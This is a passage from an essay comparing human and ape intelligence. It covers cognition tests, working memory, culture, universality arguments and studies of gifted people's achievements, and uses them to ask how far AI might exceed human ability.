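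The social result depends heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials. The social average gives equal weight to social learning, communication and understanding other minds. Without the copying task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The task still matters, because people who cannot copy a solution have to rediscover it themselves.

Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks because large differences between them cancelled out. Chimpanzees were much better with the stick, while children did better at all three tasks that required them to infer a cause before acting. Guessing makes such differences look smaller than they are. With two places to choose from, a subject who knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest scores k + (1 − k)/2. On the noise task, a score of 85% would then mean knowing the answer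 70% of the time, and 61% would mean knowing it 22% of the time. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, criticise this study and eight similar ones for comparing groups that differed in more than species. The children had lived since birth with people who point at things. The apes came from sanctuaries or other institutions, and experimenters tested them through mesh or other barriers. The groups also differed in age, and the chimpanzees and orangutans in Herrmann and colleagues' study were between 3 and 21 years old.

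Such details can matter a lot. One team reported that one-year-old children would point from a distance at toys they couldn't reach, while apes always moved closer to food before gesturing. But the children were less than two metres from the toys, and the apes were six metres from the food. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the children's distance, about half gestured from where they were, as had about half of the children. In another test of pointing, the only two apes in the test that had been raised among people did about as well as the children.

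These criticisms make it hard to say how much of the social difference is innate. But fear of the tests probably doesn't explain Herrmann and colleagues' result, since their apes approached unfamiliar people and objects more readily than the children did.

Tests of other species cast doubt on the physical result. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. A test that barely separates monkeys from apes may be too coarse to reveal a difference in general intelligence between chimpanzees and children. Two-year-olds are also a poor guide to adults, who are far better than any ape at physical reasoning. The study can't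 show how much of the adult lead comes from teaching and how much from the brain maturing after age two.

### Memory and the size of the brain

Chimpanzees have a reputation for better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) than people. Much of that reputation comes from a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught six chimpanzees to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared in random places for as little as 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the right order. A random guess had a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

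When the numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, the young chimpanzee Ayumu was right about 79% of the time, and none of nine university students scored nearly as high. The students and Ayumu's mother, Ai, got worse as the numerals appeared more briefly, but Ayumu hardly did. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees can have a better memory for numerals than adult humans.

But each student had completed a single session of 50 trials, while Ayumu had practised a great deal. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Two other students later did considerably better than Ayumu after enough training. Because practice closed the gap, the gap was not a difference of quality, and neither was the professionals' weakness at new Go openings.

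On broader measures, people seem to be well ahead. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with seven, give or take two, for adult humans. That puts chimpanzees level with children of four or five. A different kind of test gives a higher figure. In a search task described in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, the best chimpanzees remembered at least four boxes they had already opened, and one remembered more than seven.

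The human figure also depends on the definition. Read and colleagues note that another researcher estimates people can attend to about four items at once. The human advantage could be more than threefold, about twofold, or smaller still, depending on which figures are compared.

A small increase in capacity can make an impossible task possible, so a gradual change can produce what looks like a new ability. To crack a nut with stones, a chimpanzee has to keep track of the nut, the stone underneath it and the stone used as a hammer. An animal that can coordinate only two objects won't succeed however often it tries, but one that can coordinate three may learn. Read originally inferred his estimate for chimpanzees from differences in how well they crack nuts.

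Brain anatomy also suggests a gradual change. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts brain cells by dissolving the tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, which is roughly what a primate brain of that size should have. In 2009 she called it a linearly scaled-up primate brain. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, and their cortex has only about a third as many as ours.

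This is good evidence against humans having an unusual kind of brain tissue. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view that better algorithms explain most of our lead over chimpanzees, because counting cells doesn't show how they are connected. Manrique, Read and Walker argue that human working memory keeps growing through adolescence as the brain's connections develop. The brain reaches nearly its full mass in childhood, so size alone doesn't explain this growth.

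Psychologists disagree about whether human intelligence differs in kind from that of other animals. In the 2008 paper "Darwin's Mistake", Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that it does. In their view, other animals respond to similarities they can perceive, but only humans reason about the roles that things play in a relation. For example, people can see that a password is to an account as a key is to a lock, although a password looks nothing like a key. In 2024, Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued instead that uniquely human intelligence came from a general increase in how much information the brain can process.

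The two accounts may describe the same facts. To see that a password is to an account as a key is to a lock, someone has to consider all four items together. A mind that can handle only two or three items at once might fail at every such analogy, and an observer would reasonably conclude that it couldn't reason about relations. If capacity is the cause, a mind that could handle 20 items might likewise succeed at things people have no name for. But if humans have a separate mechanism that other animals lack, extra capacity might bring no comparable change.

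### What culture added

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his book *The Secret of Our Success* that humans owe their power mainly to culture. People copy each other's methods, including ones they don't understand, and pass them on with improvements. Over many generations this produces tools and knowledge that no individual could invent. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum discussion about the ape analogy, summarizes his evidence. European explorers often died in places where local people lived comfortably, because they didn't know the local techniques. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats when their populations became too small to maintain the skill.

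A simple model shows why reliable copying matters so much. Suppose each generation invents one new technique and keeps a share s of the techniques it inherits. The number of techniques eventually settles at

1 / (1 − s).

If each generation invents one technique, a species that keeps half of what it inherits never has more than two. One that keeps 90% approaches 10, and one that keeps 99% approaches 100. If nothing is lost, the number grows without limit. Doubling each generation's inventiveness only doubles these totals, so a modest improvement in copying can raise them far more than a large increase in individual intelligence. In Herrmann and colleagues' tests, copying was also the task with the widest gap between children and apes.

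The timing of human progress fits this explanation. Our species is roughly 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Barak and Edelman estimate that the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in the size of the world economy and a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure in space, though people's brains were no better than those of hunter-gatherers. They say Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more discoveries, not necessarily because he was smarter.

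The writer David Chapman, quoted in the forum discussion, goes further, saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But a commenter in the same discussion argues that early members of our species were already better than other animals at passing on culture, because they depended on elaborate ways of preparing food, which they had to learn from each other.

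Grace makes the cultural argument with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of many generations, including Alice's, and from a society that coordinates millions of people. Grace writes that we shouldn't expect a machine with human-level intelligence to do much better than Alice if it had to start with nothing.

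Grace also concludes that a single machine slightly smarter than people shouldn't be expected to produce better weapons by itself, since about 100,000 people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Someone twice as clever as everyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good, because they use the same technology as their neighbours. But Grace thinks AI systems would probably learn from humanity's written knowledge and coordinate with each other better than people do. The cultural explanation is therefore a stronger reason to doubt what a lone genius could achieve than what a large group of machines could.

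Alice and Bob also differ only in their circumstances, because both have human brains. The opposite comparison keeps the circumstances the same and changes the brain. A chimpanzee raised in Bob's house would have the same books, tools and neighbours, and might learn to understand pointing, but it would not learn to read. Culture therefore explains why Bob can do more than Alice, but not why he can do more than the chimpanzee, which lacks a brain that can absorb that culture.

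Culture and individual intelligence may have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In similar zoo conditions, the Sumatran animals were better at solving problems. This fits the hypothesis that animals with more opportunities to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone. But the study compared only two species, which may differ for other reasons.

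### Whether the step can happen twice

Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that AI can't be to us what we are to chimpanzees, because the most important human advances produced abilities that hadn't existed before. Humans acquired symbolic language, which let them describe the world and develop theories about it. They also began to improve on their ancestors' tools, which gave them books, farms and power stations. A more intelligent species could extend these achievements but couldn't be the first to have them.

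Vinding's clearest example is physics. People once had no theory of how planets move, and now they can predict planetary positions very accurately. A superintelligence could improve the predictions slightly, but that would matter less than having a theory in the first place. He also stresses that most of the change happened between early humans and modern ones, as culture developed, rather than between apes and early humans.

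He adds that people can already understand much about minds more capable than their own. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have sciences of the mind. Ramez Naam points out that people can calculate the limits that physics sets on even a computer the size of a solar system.

This is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible in every respect, but a weaker one to the claim that people couldn't compete with it. Someone can understand how a chess engine works, know the physical limits of the computer it runs on, and still lose every game. Similarly, a chimpanzee is vulnerable to a rifle partly because it has no concept of one, but understanding rifles better wouldn't protect it from being shot.

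Comparisons between animal species provide some support for a threshold. According to the opening post of the forum discussion, chimpanzees are probably smarter than leopards but don't dominate them, and leopards sometimes kill them. Grace also notes that elephants don't rule over gnats. Only humans dominate nearly all other species, which fits the idea that intelligence brings great power only after a species starts to accumulate knowledge. If power rose steadily with intelligence, more intelligent species should usually control less intelligent ones.

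There may be more thresholds ahead. No animal could have listed language as an option before it existed, and people may be missing another option in the same way. Vinding's argument shows that nobody can invent language for the first time again, but not that language was the last invention of its kind. The forum post leaves open whether another threshold exists, which seems right.

Chimpanzees may also have some culture. Groups of wild apes have their own traditions, and *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, a review of research on ape culture, describes a long-standing complaint that researchers assume differences between human groups are cultural but demand proof of the exact learning mechanism for apes. If apes have a little culture, the human step was from a little to a lot, and a step of that kind could happen again.

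Even if the threshold can be crossed only once, a species that has crossed it can still fall far behind. In the model of inherited techniques, suppose two groups never lose a technique, but one invents 1 per generation and the other invents 1,000. The second group will always have 1,000 times as many techniques, though neither has a kind of ability that the other lacks. People would keep up with machines that invented faster only if they could learn what the machines invented. Grace expects that they often could, because AI systems owned by people would probably sell their work and so add to the techniques available to everyone.

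### What evolution was selecting for

In a 2018 essay on how quickly AI might develop, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason why the human case may mislead. He argued that evolution was selecting chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in forests, which depended mostly on things other than an aptitude for science, technology or accumulating culture. Our ancestors' brains improved because that helped them survive and reproduce, until they could sustain cumulative culture. Human power then grew extremely fast by evolutionary standards.

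By analogy, suppose a workshop makes ever better clocks and never considers any other use for gears. Then somebody discovers that its latest gears are precise enough for a calculating machine. Calculating power jumps from zero, although the gears have improved steadily. If the workshop had tried to build calculators from the start, it would have sold many poor ones first, and the final improvement would have looked small.

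AI developers are like the second workshop, because they want their systems to be useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expects AI to pass through many intermediate levels of usefulness instead of jumping suddenly, as in the change from apes to humans. People would then have time to see what was coming and to use the weaker systems themselves. The argument is weaker if developers also neglect something important. A training goal can leave out an ability that later turns out to matter. For example, Go programs trained for years to beat copies of themselves and never learned to protect a ring of stones.

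The argument is about how suddenly new abilities appear, not how far they can go. If anything, it supports Yudkowsky's view that abilities far beyond ours are possible, since evolution never selected human brains for engineering. Someone can accept that a second gap would open gradually and still expect it to become as wide as the one between apes and humans.

### The argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most ambitious argument that no second gap is possible. It relies on universality, which is a system's ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that can imitate every other computing machine if it has the right instructions. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same instructions, and so could compute by hand, one step at a time, anything that an AI system computes.

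In his 2011 book The Beginning of Infinity, Deutsch extends this from calculation to understanding. He describes people as universal explainers, who can create and criticise explanations of anything that has an explanation. On this view, chimpanzees lack the ability, humans have it completely, and there are no levels between or above these. A machine might have more speed and memory, but people can get those by building computers. Deutsch compares the idea of a world that humans cannot understand, even in principle, to belief in the supernatural.

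Barak and Edelman apply a similar idea to societies, using the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A single cell can do almost nothing, but with a suitable rule and enough cells, the grid can imitate any computer. Once a system crosses that threshold, its power depends on its total resources and no longer on the complexity of each part. Language, printing and the internet likewise let many people achieve together what none could alone. Barak and Edelman therefore doubt that AI will bring a "second phase transition" that puts it as far above humans as humans are above other animals.

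This version doesn't depend on how clever any individual is, so a machine beating the best person at chess doesn't refute it. Its supporters can point out that people used computers to solve checkers, and that a person with enough time and paper could have done the same.

### Time, memory and understanding

This argument depends heavily on the phrase "given enough time and memory". A person who checked one checkers position per second would need more than three million years to examine the 10^14 positions in the forward search. Eight billion people who divided the work perfectly could finish in about three and a half hours. But they would have to organise and check the work, and if each person made one mistake in 1,000 positions, there would be 100 billion mistakes. Barak and Edelman are right that resources can replace individual ability, though only when the work divides well.

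Discovery may divide less well. Imagine a field with 1,000 known facts, where an important idea becomes obvious to anyone who considers the right few together. Nobody knows which facts those are, and considering one combination takes ten seconds. The table shows how long it would take to try every combination without a break.

| Facts to consider together | Combinations | One person | 10,000 people |
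|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 58 days | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 166 million | 53 years | 2 days |
| 4 | 41 billion | 13,000 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 2.6 million years | 260 years |

In principle, a universal mind could reach every idea in the table. In practice, one person searching alone for a lifetime could reach the ideas that combine three facts, and a profession of 10,000 people could reach those that combine four. Ideas that combine five would be out of reach for anyone who had to search this way. A mind that could hold many more facts at once and see which belonged together would not need to search.

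The same arithmetic limits machines. A machine that searched a million times faster than one person would get through the combinations of five facts in under three years, but those of six would take more than 400. A person who managed combinations of three facts would be only two facts behind. Speed alone gives diminishing returns here, and the large gains come from choosing better what to consider. Scientists don't try combinations blindly either, so the size of those gains depends on how much better than scientists a machine could choose, which we can't infer from universality.

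A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one short piece of text. A person doing one per second would need over 6,000 years for each piece, and might still have no idea what the text was about. If the text described a new theory, it would be odd to say that the person had discovered the theory or could use it.

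Turing's result therefore doesn't establish Deutsch's stronger claim about explanations. The simplest universal machines follow only a handful of rules for reading and changing symbols. Inoue and Matsuzawa's chimpanzees learned to put numerals in order, so perhaps a trainer could teach one of them such a set of rules. With an endless strip of paper, that chimpanzee could then carry out any computation, but it still wouldn't understand any physics. What separates us from chimpanzees must therefore be something more than the ability to compute anything in principle, and people may have only part of it.

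Deutsch can reply that explaining is a different ability from rule-following, and that humans show no sign of a limit on it. People evolved to deal with objects of middling size and speed, yet they have developed theories of atoms, curved space and the first moments of the universe. This is impressive evidence that human understanding extends far beyond what it evolved for, but it comes only from successes, because nobody can list the explanations people have failed to think of.

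### Problems that may be closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem, he called a mind "cognitively closed" to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and we may be able to grasp things that a monkey can't. He saw no reason why humans should be able to grasp everything.

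McGinn's main example is consciousness. He believed that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people can't form a concept of that property. They learn about their experience by looking inwards and about the brain by observing it, and he argued that neither method reveals the link between experience and the brain. This answers the comparison with the supernatural, since a fact can be natural and still be beyond a particular kind of mind.

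People on the other side point out that humans can at least state the problem of consciousness, whereas a monkey can't wonder about electrons. Being able to state a question suggests that someone has some of the concepts needed to answer it, but not necessarily all of them. A child can ask why the sky is blue years before understanding the answer, although the child can grow up and learn.

Such a limit is hard to recognise in one's own thinking. For example, a notation for whole numbers is universal in the sense that it can express every whole number, so someone who had never thought of fractions would find nothing missing. Yet people later invented fractions, then negative and complex numbers, which supports Deutsch's view that humans can extend their concepts when they need to. Unsolved problems alone can't settle the disagreement, because a problem that has gone unsolved for centuries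 may be beyond human ability or may just be difficult.

Even if McGinn is right that human minds cannot solve some problems, those problems matter to the dispute about AI only if solving them would be useful. A machine might gain no advantage over people by explaining consciousness, but it could gain an enormous one by mastering an area of engineering that people cannot understand.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

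Experiments could test whether apes differ from humans in capacity or in kind. Researchers could give apes problems about relations and vary how many items each problem requires them to consider at once. If capacity is the limit, apes should solve the problems with two or three items and fail as the number rises, and people should fail in the same way at a higher number. If Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right, apes should fail even the smallest problems whenever the answer doesn't depend on how things look.

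The cultural explanation predicts that upbringing and copying matter most. To test it fairly and answer the criticisms of Leavens and colleagues, researchers would have to compare children with apes that had similar experience of people, using the same procedures at several ages. If those apes copied much as children do but still failed to learn mathematics or grammar, copying could not be the whole explanation.

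Archaeology records the order of events. Read and colleagues find that stone tools became more complex as working memory grew in our ancestors, which suggests a gradual change in capacity. But Herrmann and colleagues note few signs of elaborate cultural differences between groups of Homo erectus, an early human species, one to two million years ago. The cultural explanation would gain support if brains grew for a million years with little effect on technology, and technology then advanced rapidly without any further change in the brain. The evidence is thin, because stone survives far better than wood, leather or speech, and researchers have to infer working memory from the same tools they want it to explain.

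We will learn more from machines than from apes about whether there is a gap above humans. Suppose an AI system makes a discovery that experts can confirm but don't understand. We could give the experts years of teaching, unlimited notes and ordinary computers, then test whether they can apply the discovery to new cases. On Deutsch's view, some of them should eventually succeed. If they repeatedly failed while a machine of a different design learned the idea easily from the same lessons, that would be the best evidence yet that there are ideas humans can't understand. Without the second machine, the experts' failure might only mean that the discovery has no short explanation for anyone, as with some chess endgames. Grandmasters have learned ideas from AlphaZero, which slightly supports Deutsch's view, but the researchers had first discarded every idea that a weaker program couldn't learn.

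## Differences among people, and how wide the human range is

Differences in ability among people are small compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees, but researchers can measure them and track people's achievements for decades. If very able people were already close to the limit of what intelligence can do, the most able among them should achieve little more than the others. In science and invention, they achieve considerably more. The evidence from pay and leadership is mixed, partly because salaries and promotions depend on more than ability.

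People also disagree about how wide the human range is. If an average person and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds, a machine that matched the average person might soon pass Einstein.

### Achievement within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has followed gifted American children into adulthood since the 1970s. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports more than 5,000 participants in five groups. Ordinary school tests can't separate such children, because many of them get nearly everything right, so researchers gave them the SAT, a college entrance exam for students of about 17, before they were 13.

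In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1% of their age group into quarters by score. Over 25 years later, those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent, or an income in the top 5%. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population. Similar differences appeared among people with the same level of education from comparable universities.

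In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before age 13, and compared them in their mid-30s with 586 people who had entered leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science.

| Group | With a doctorate | With a patent |
|---|---|---|
| General population | About 1% | About 1% |
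| Top 1% (SMPY's first two groups) | 28% of men, 24% of women | – |
| Top 0.01% | 52% | 14.5% |
| Graduate students | 78% | 26.6% |

The top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135, and the top 0.01% at about 156. The top 0.01% group earned doctorates at roughly twice the rate of the top 1% group, so ability still predicted achievement far above the level where people often think it stops mattering.

The early test score was not the only thing that mattered. The graduate students had more patents than the top 0.01%, although they had not been selected for an early score. They had chosen fields where patents are common, and the men among them worked about three hours a week longer than the men in the top 0.01%. When Lubinski and colleagues counted only the people who had qualified through mathematics, the patent rate for the top 0.01% rose to 19%, still below the graduate students' rate.

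Two equally able groups can also achieve quite different things. Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review gives results for 320 of SMPY's most able participants and 259 similar people from a Duke University programme. In the SMPY group, 24% had published a peer-reviewed paper and 15% had a patent, compared with 39% and 9% in the Duke group.

The ablest have a smaller advantage in earning tenure at research universities. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science by someone who joined the study at age 11, quotes a tenure rate of 4.1% across two SMPY groups after four decades. The rate was 7.5% for SMPY's ablest participants and 4.3% for the Duke group. Both had about ten years less to earn tenure, so the comparison probably understates their advantage.

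None of this evidence comes from experiments, so some of the difference may come from better opportunities. For example, talent searches invite high scorers to accelerated summer courses.

### Why studies can miss the benefit

Studies of able people often find that test scores predict success only weakly. One reason is restriction of range, which means that a selected group varies less than the population it came from. Correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. If ability and achievement have a correlation of r in the whole population, and ability varies only u times as much within the selected group, the correlation in that group is

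r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

In the top 1% of a normal distribution, the standard deviation of ability is about 0.31 times that of the whole population. A correlation of 0.50 between ability and achievement in the whole population falls to 0.18 in this group, even though each extra point of ability adds just as much to achievement.

The benefit of greater ability is easier to see in rare achievements. Suppose ability and achievement have a correlation of 0.50, and only 1% of people reach some level of achievement. If both are normally distributed, a person of average ability has a 0.4% chance of reaching that level, compared with 11% for someone 2.5 standard deviations above average and 29% for someone 3.7 above. Lubinski and Benbow argue that studies reporting a threshold, beyond which more ability stops helping, used tests that were too easy, too few people, outcomes that were too common,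 or too short a follow-up.

Larger studies of ordinary people also find no threshold beyond which higher scores stop helping. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) analysed data on 48,558 people from four British and American studies. A straight-line relationship between ability in youth and later success explained between 0.2% and 26% of the variation, depending on the outcome. Allowing the line to curve explained only another 0.1% on average. But a representative sample of that size would contain only about five people from the top 0.01%, so it is weak evidence about the extremes.

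Different outcomes can vary with ability in different ways. In *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, a British study, people of average ability had more debt than those with high or low ability. Savings rose at an increasing rate with ability, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for income.

### Test scores of top earners

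The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test. Average scores rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige among top professions, such as doctor, judge and professor, were also unrelated to test scores.

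According to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), the men took the test at 18 or 19, and the researchers followed their careers for 11 years around age 40. The test was scored from 1 to 9, and about 15% of the men scored 8 or 9, so it could not distinguish an unusually able man from the ablest in 10,000.

Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people at each income, not the average income of people at each level of ability. Suppose pay rises steadily with ability, but one person in 100, chosen at random, inherits a fortune. The heirs fill the top 1% of incomes, and their average ability is the same as the whole population's. Average ability then drops at the top of the income scale, even though extra ability still raises everyone's pay as much as before. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck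 and social background do play a large part in the highest salaries.

Finnish data from similar military tests show no plateau. In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) found that average ability rises faster near the top of the income scale. In the top 1% of earners, 29% of men had the highest score on the nine-point scale. In the other direction, average income kept rising with ability, and slightly faster at the top. A finer measure of ability hardly changed the results, which makes it less likely that a coarse scale caused the Swedish plateau.

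Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a later paper by Terviö with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, which covers more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Scores did not plateau among the highest earners in either country. Men in the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above middle earners, so their ability was similar to that of Sweden's top earners. Terviö could not explain why scores plateau in Sweden but not in the other two countries. Until somebody can, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence of a general limit on the value of intelligence.

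### Test scores of leaders

Barak and Edelman use another set of Swedish military scores, from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, to support their argument that intelligence helps less with long-range plans. The table gives scores in standard deviations above the mean and annual earnings in Swedish kronor.

| Occupation | Test score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
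| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |

Leaders score lower than doctors, though many earn more. Sweden has far more men who score above +1.2 than it has large companies, so boards could choose all their chief executives from that group, but they evidently look for other things as well. Barak and Edelman add that leaders who succeed in one setting often fail in another that seems similar, which suggests that leadership talent is hard to measure or transfer.

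The table also contains evidence on the other side. Chief executives' scores rise with company size, from +0.4 to +0.85. This may mean that ability helps people run larger organisations, or that larger companies recruit from better universities.

The average intelligence score of people in a job doesn't show how much a more intelligent person would improve the results, because it also depends on how people are selected. Medical schools select students largely by academic performance, while company boards choosing leaders may care more about experience, confidence and contacts. Suppose a job depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, including intelligence. Someone whose total is 3.7 standard deviations above average, a level about one person in 10,000 reaches, will typically be only 0.9 standard deviations above average on each trait. An exceptional leader would therefore typically score only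 modestly above average on intelligence, even if more intelligence always helps.

The same example supports Barak and Edelman in another way. A mind ten standard deviations above average in intelligence, but average in the other 15 traits, would have a total only 2.5 standard deviations above average, so it would be a worse leader than the human. A machine would need to do well on many of the traits, or use its intelligence to make up for the ones it lacked.

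Pay is an even less reliable guide to what people can do with their ability. A mathematician who proves a useful theorem receives almost nothing from the people who use it. In Lubinski and colleagues' study, the graduate students had more patents, but nearly everyone earning over $250,000 was in the other group. Inventions are a more direct measure, though patents vary greatly in value. Terviö cites a Finnish finding that about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

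### The village idiot and Einstein

The most intelligent people don't run the world, which may suggest that extra intelligence brings little power. One reply is that they differ too little from everyone else to test this fairly. Yudkowsky has long argued that people exaggerate the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein because they rarely think about intelligence outside the human range.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes the argument that human brains are nearly identical in structure, and that far more evolution separates mice from chimpanzees than separates an average person from Einstein. An AI might therefore take a decade to go from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's, another decade to reach an average person's, and one more day to reach Einstein's.

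Games provide evidence against such a rapid crossing. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Backgammon programs took about two decades. Go programs had also improved gradually, but the last stage was quick. No program had beaten a professional without a handicap as of September 2015, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

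The time machines take to go from beginner to champion level depends on how fast they improve as well as how wide the human range is. If beginners and champions are 2,000 Elo points apart, a machine that gains 50 points a year would cross the range in 40 years. At 1,000 points a year, it would take two years. The slow progress of chess programs therefore doesn't prove that the human range is wide compared with what is possible.

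Grace considers whether a program that worked more like a brain might cross the human range faster. Brain size varies by about 10% among people, so doubling it would be an increase of about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, which implies a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points at chess. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware. At those rates, gaining 2,000 points would require about seven doublings of brain size, compared with 33 to 67 doublings of hardware for a program. Grace calls the correlations problematic, and nobody has observed a human brain close to twice the normal size.

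### Better copies of one design

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that AI will progress quickly through the range of human ability. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds, because the slow ones have faults such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic might fix one of these in an afternoon, but someone who has just built a slow car from scratch could need much longer to turn it into a rocket car.

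The smartest people may have the same design as everyone else, with fewer harmful mutations. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them gradually. This balance would produce a spread of ability whether the design was easy or hard to improve. Differences among people might then show how much mutations can impair the human design, but little about how hard it would be to improve on it.

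This explanation allows for intelligence far above that of the best human. Suppose people carry an average of 100 equally harmful mutations that affect intelligence, with a standard deviation of 10. The luckiest person in 10,000 still carries about 65. A person with none would be ten standard deviations above average, but nobody like that has ever lived. Alexander cites a much larger estimate by the physicist Stephen Hsu, that genetic engineering could in theory produce people 100 standard deviations above average. These calculations assume that small effects keep adding up far beyond anything observed, so they are poor guides to what would happen.

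A reader suggested to Grace that computers might also progress quickly from worse to better copies of one design. She replied that it would be strange for AI developers to have an excellent design and only broken examples of it. However, training can quickly turn a finished design into a strong player. In 2017, AlphaZero took about four hours to go from random moves to better chess than the leading engine, although people had needed decades of research to find a method that could do this.

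### Attempts to reconcile the evidence

Alexander accepts Grace's data but thinks harmful mutations don't explain enough, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immense. He considers several other ways to reconcile the facts.

One explanation he offers is that the brain is badly suited to chess. He compares it to a powerful gaming computer on which a child is allowed to run only the building game Minecraft. If she builds a calculator out of blocks inside the game, it will be extremely slow, however fast the computer is. Weak chess players may use their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while strong players have found a way to use more of the brain's power. But then machines should cross the human range quickly at tasks that suit the brain, such as seeing and moving, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

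Another possibility is that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but handled icy roads worse. Alexander finds it surprising that the average falls in the human range so often.

He also considers whether the human range might be enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that started at zero and gained four points a year would match the chimpanzee after five years and Einstein after 50, and it would spend most of that time in the human range. Human brains do vary a lot in size. In one sample of 46 men, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. The gap between the smallest of these and a large chimpanzee brain is not much bigger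 than that range.

If evolution covered such a distance in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works. A machine would therefore take longer to cross a wide human range, but the width of that range would not lower the limit on intelligence.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different scales. People differ little in brain anatomy but widely in chess results. Similarly, a champion can make only slightly larger errors on average than a perfect player and still lose almost every game to it. Both descriptions are correct, but we can't infer from either how far Einstein was from the best possible mind.

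### How quickly machines cross the range now

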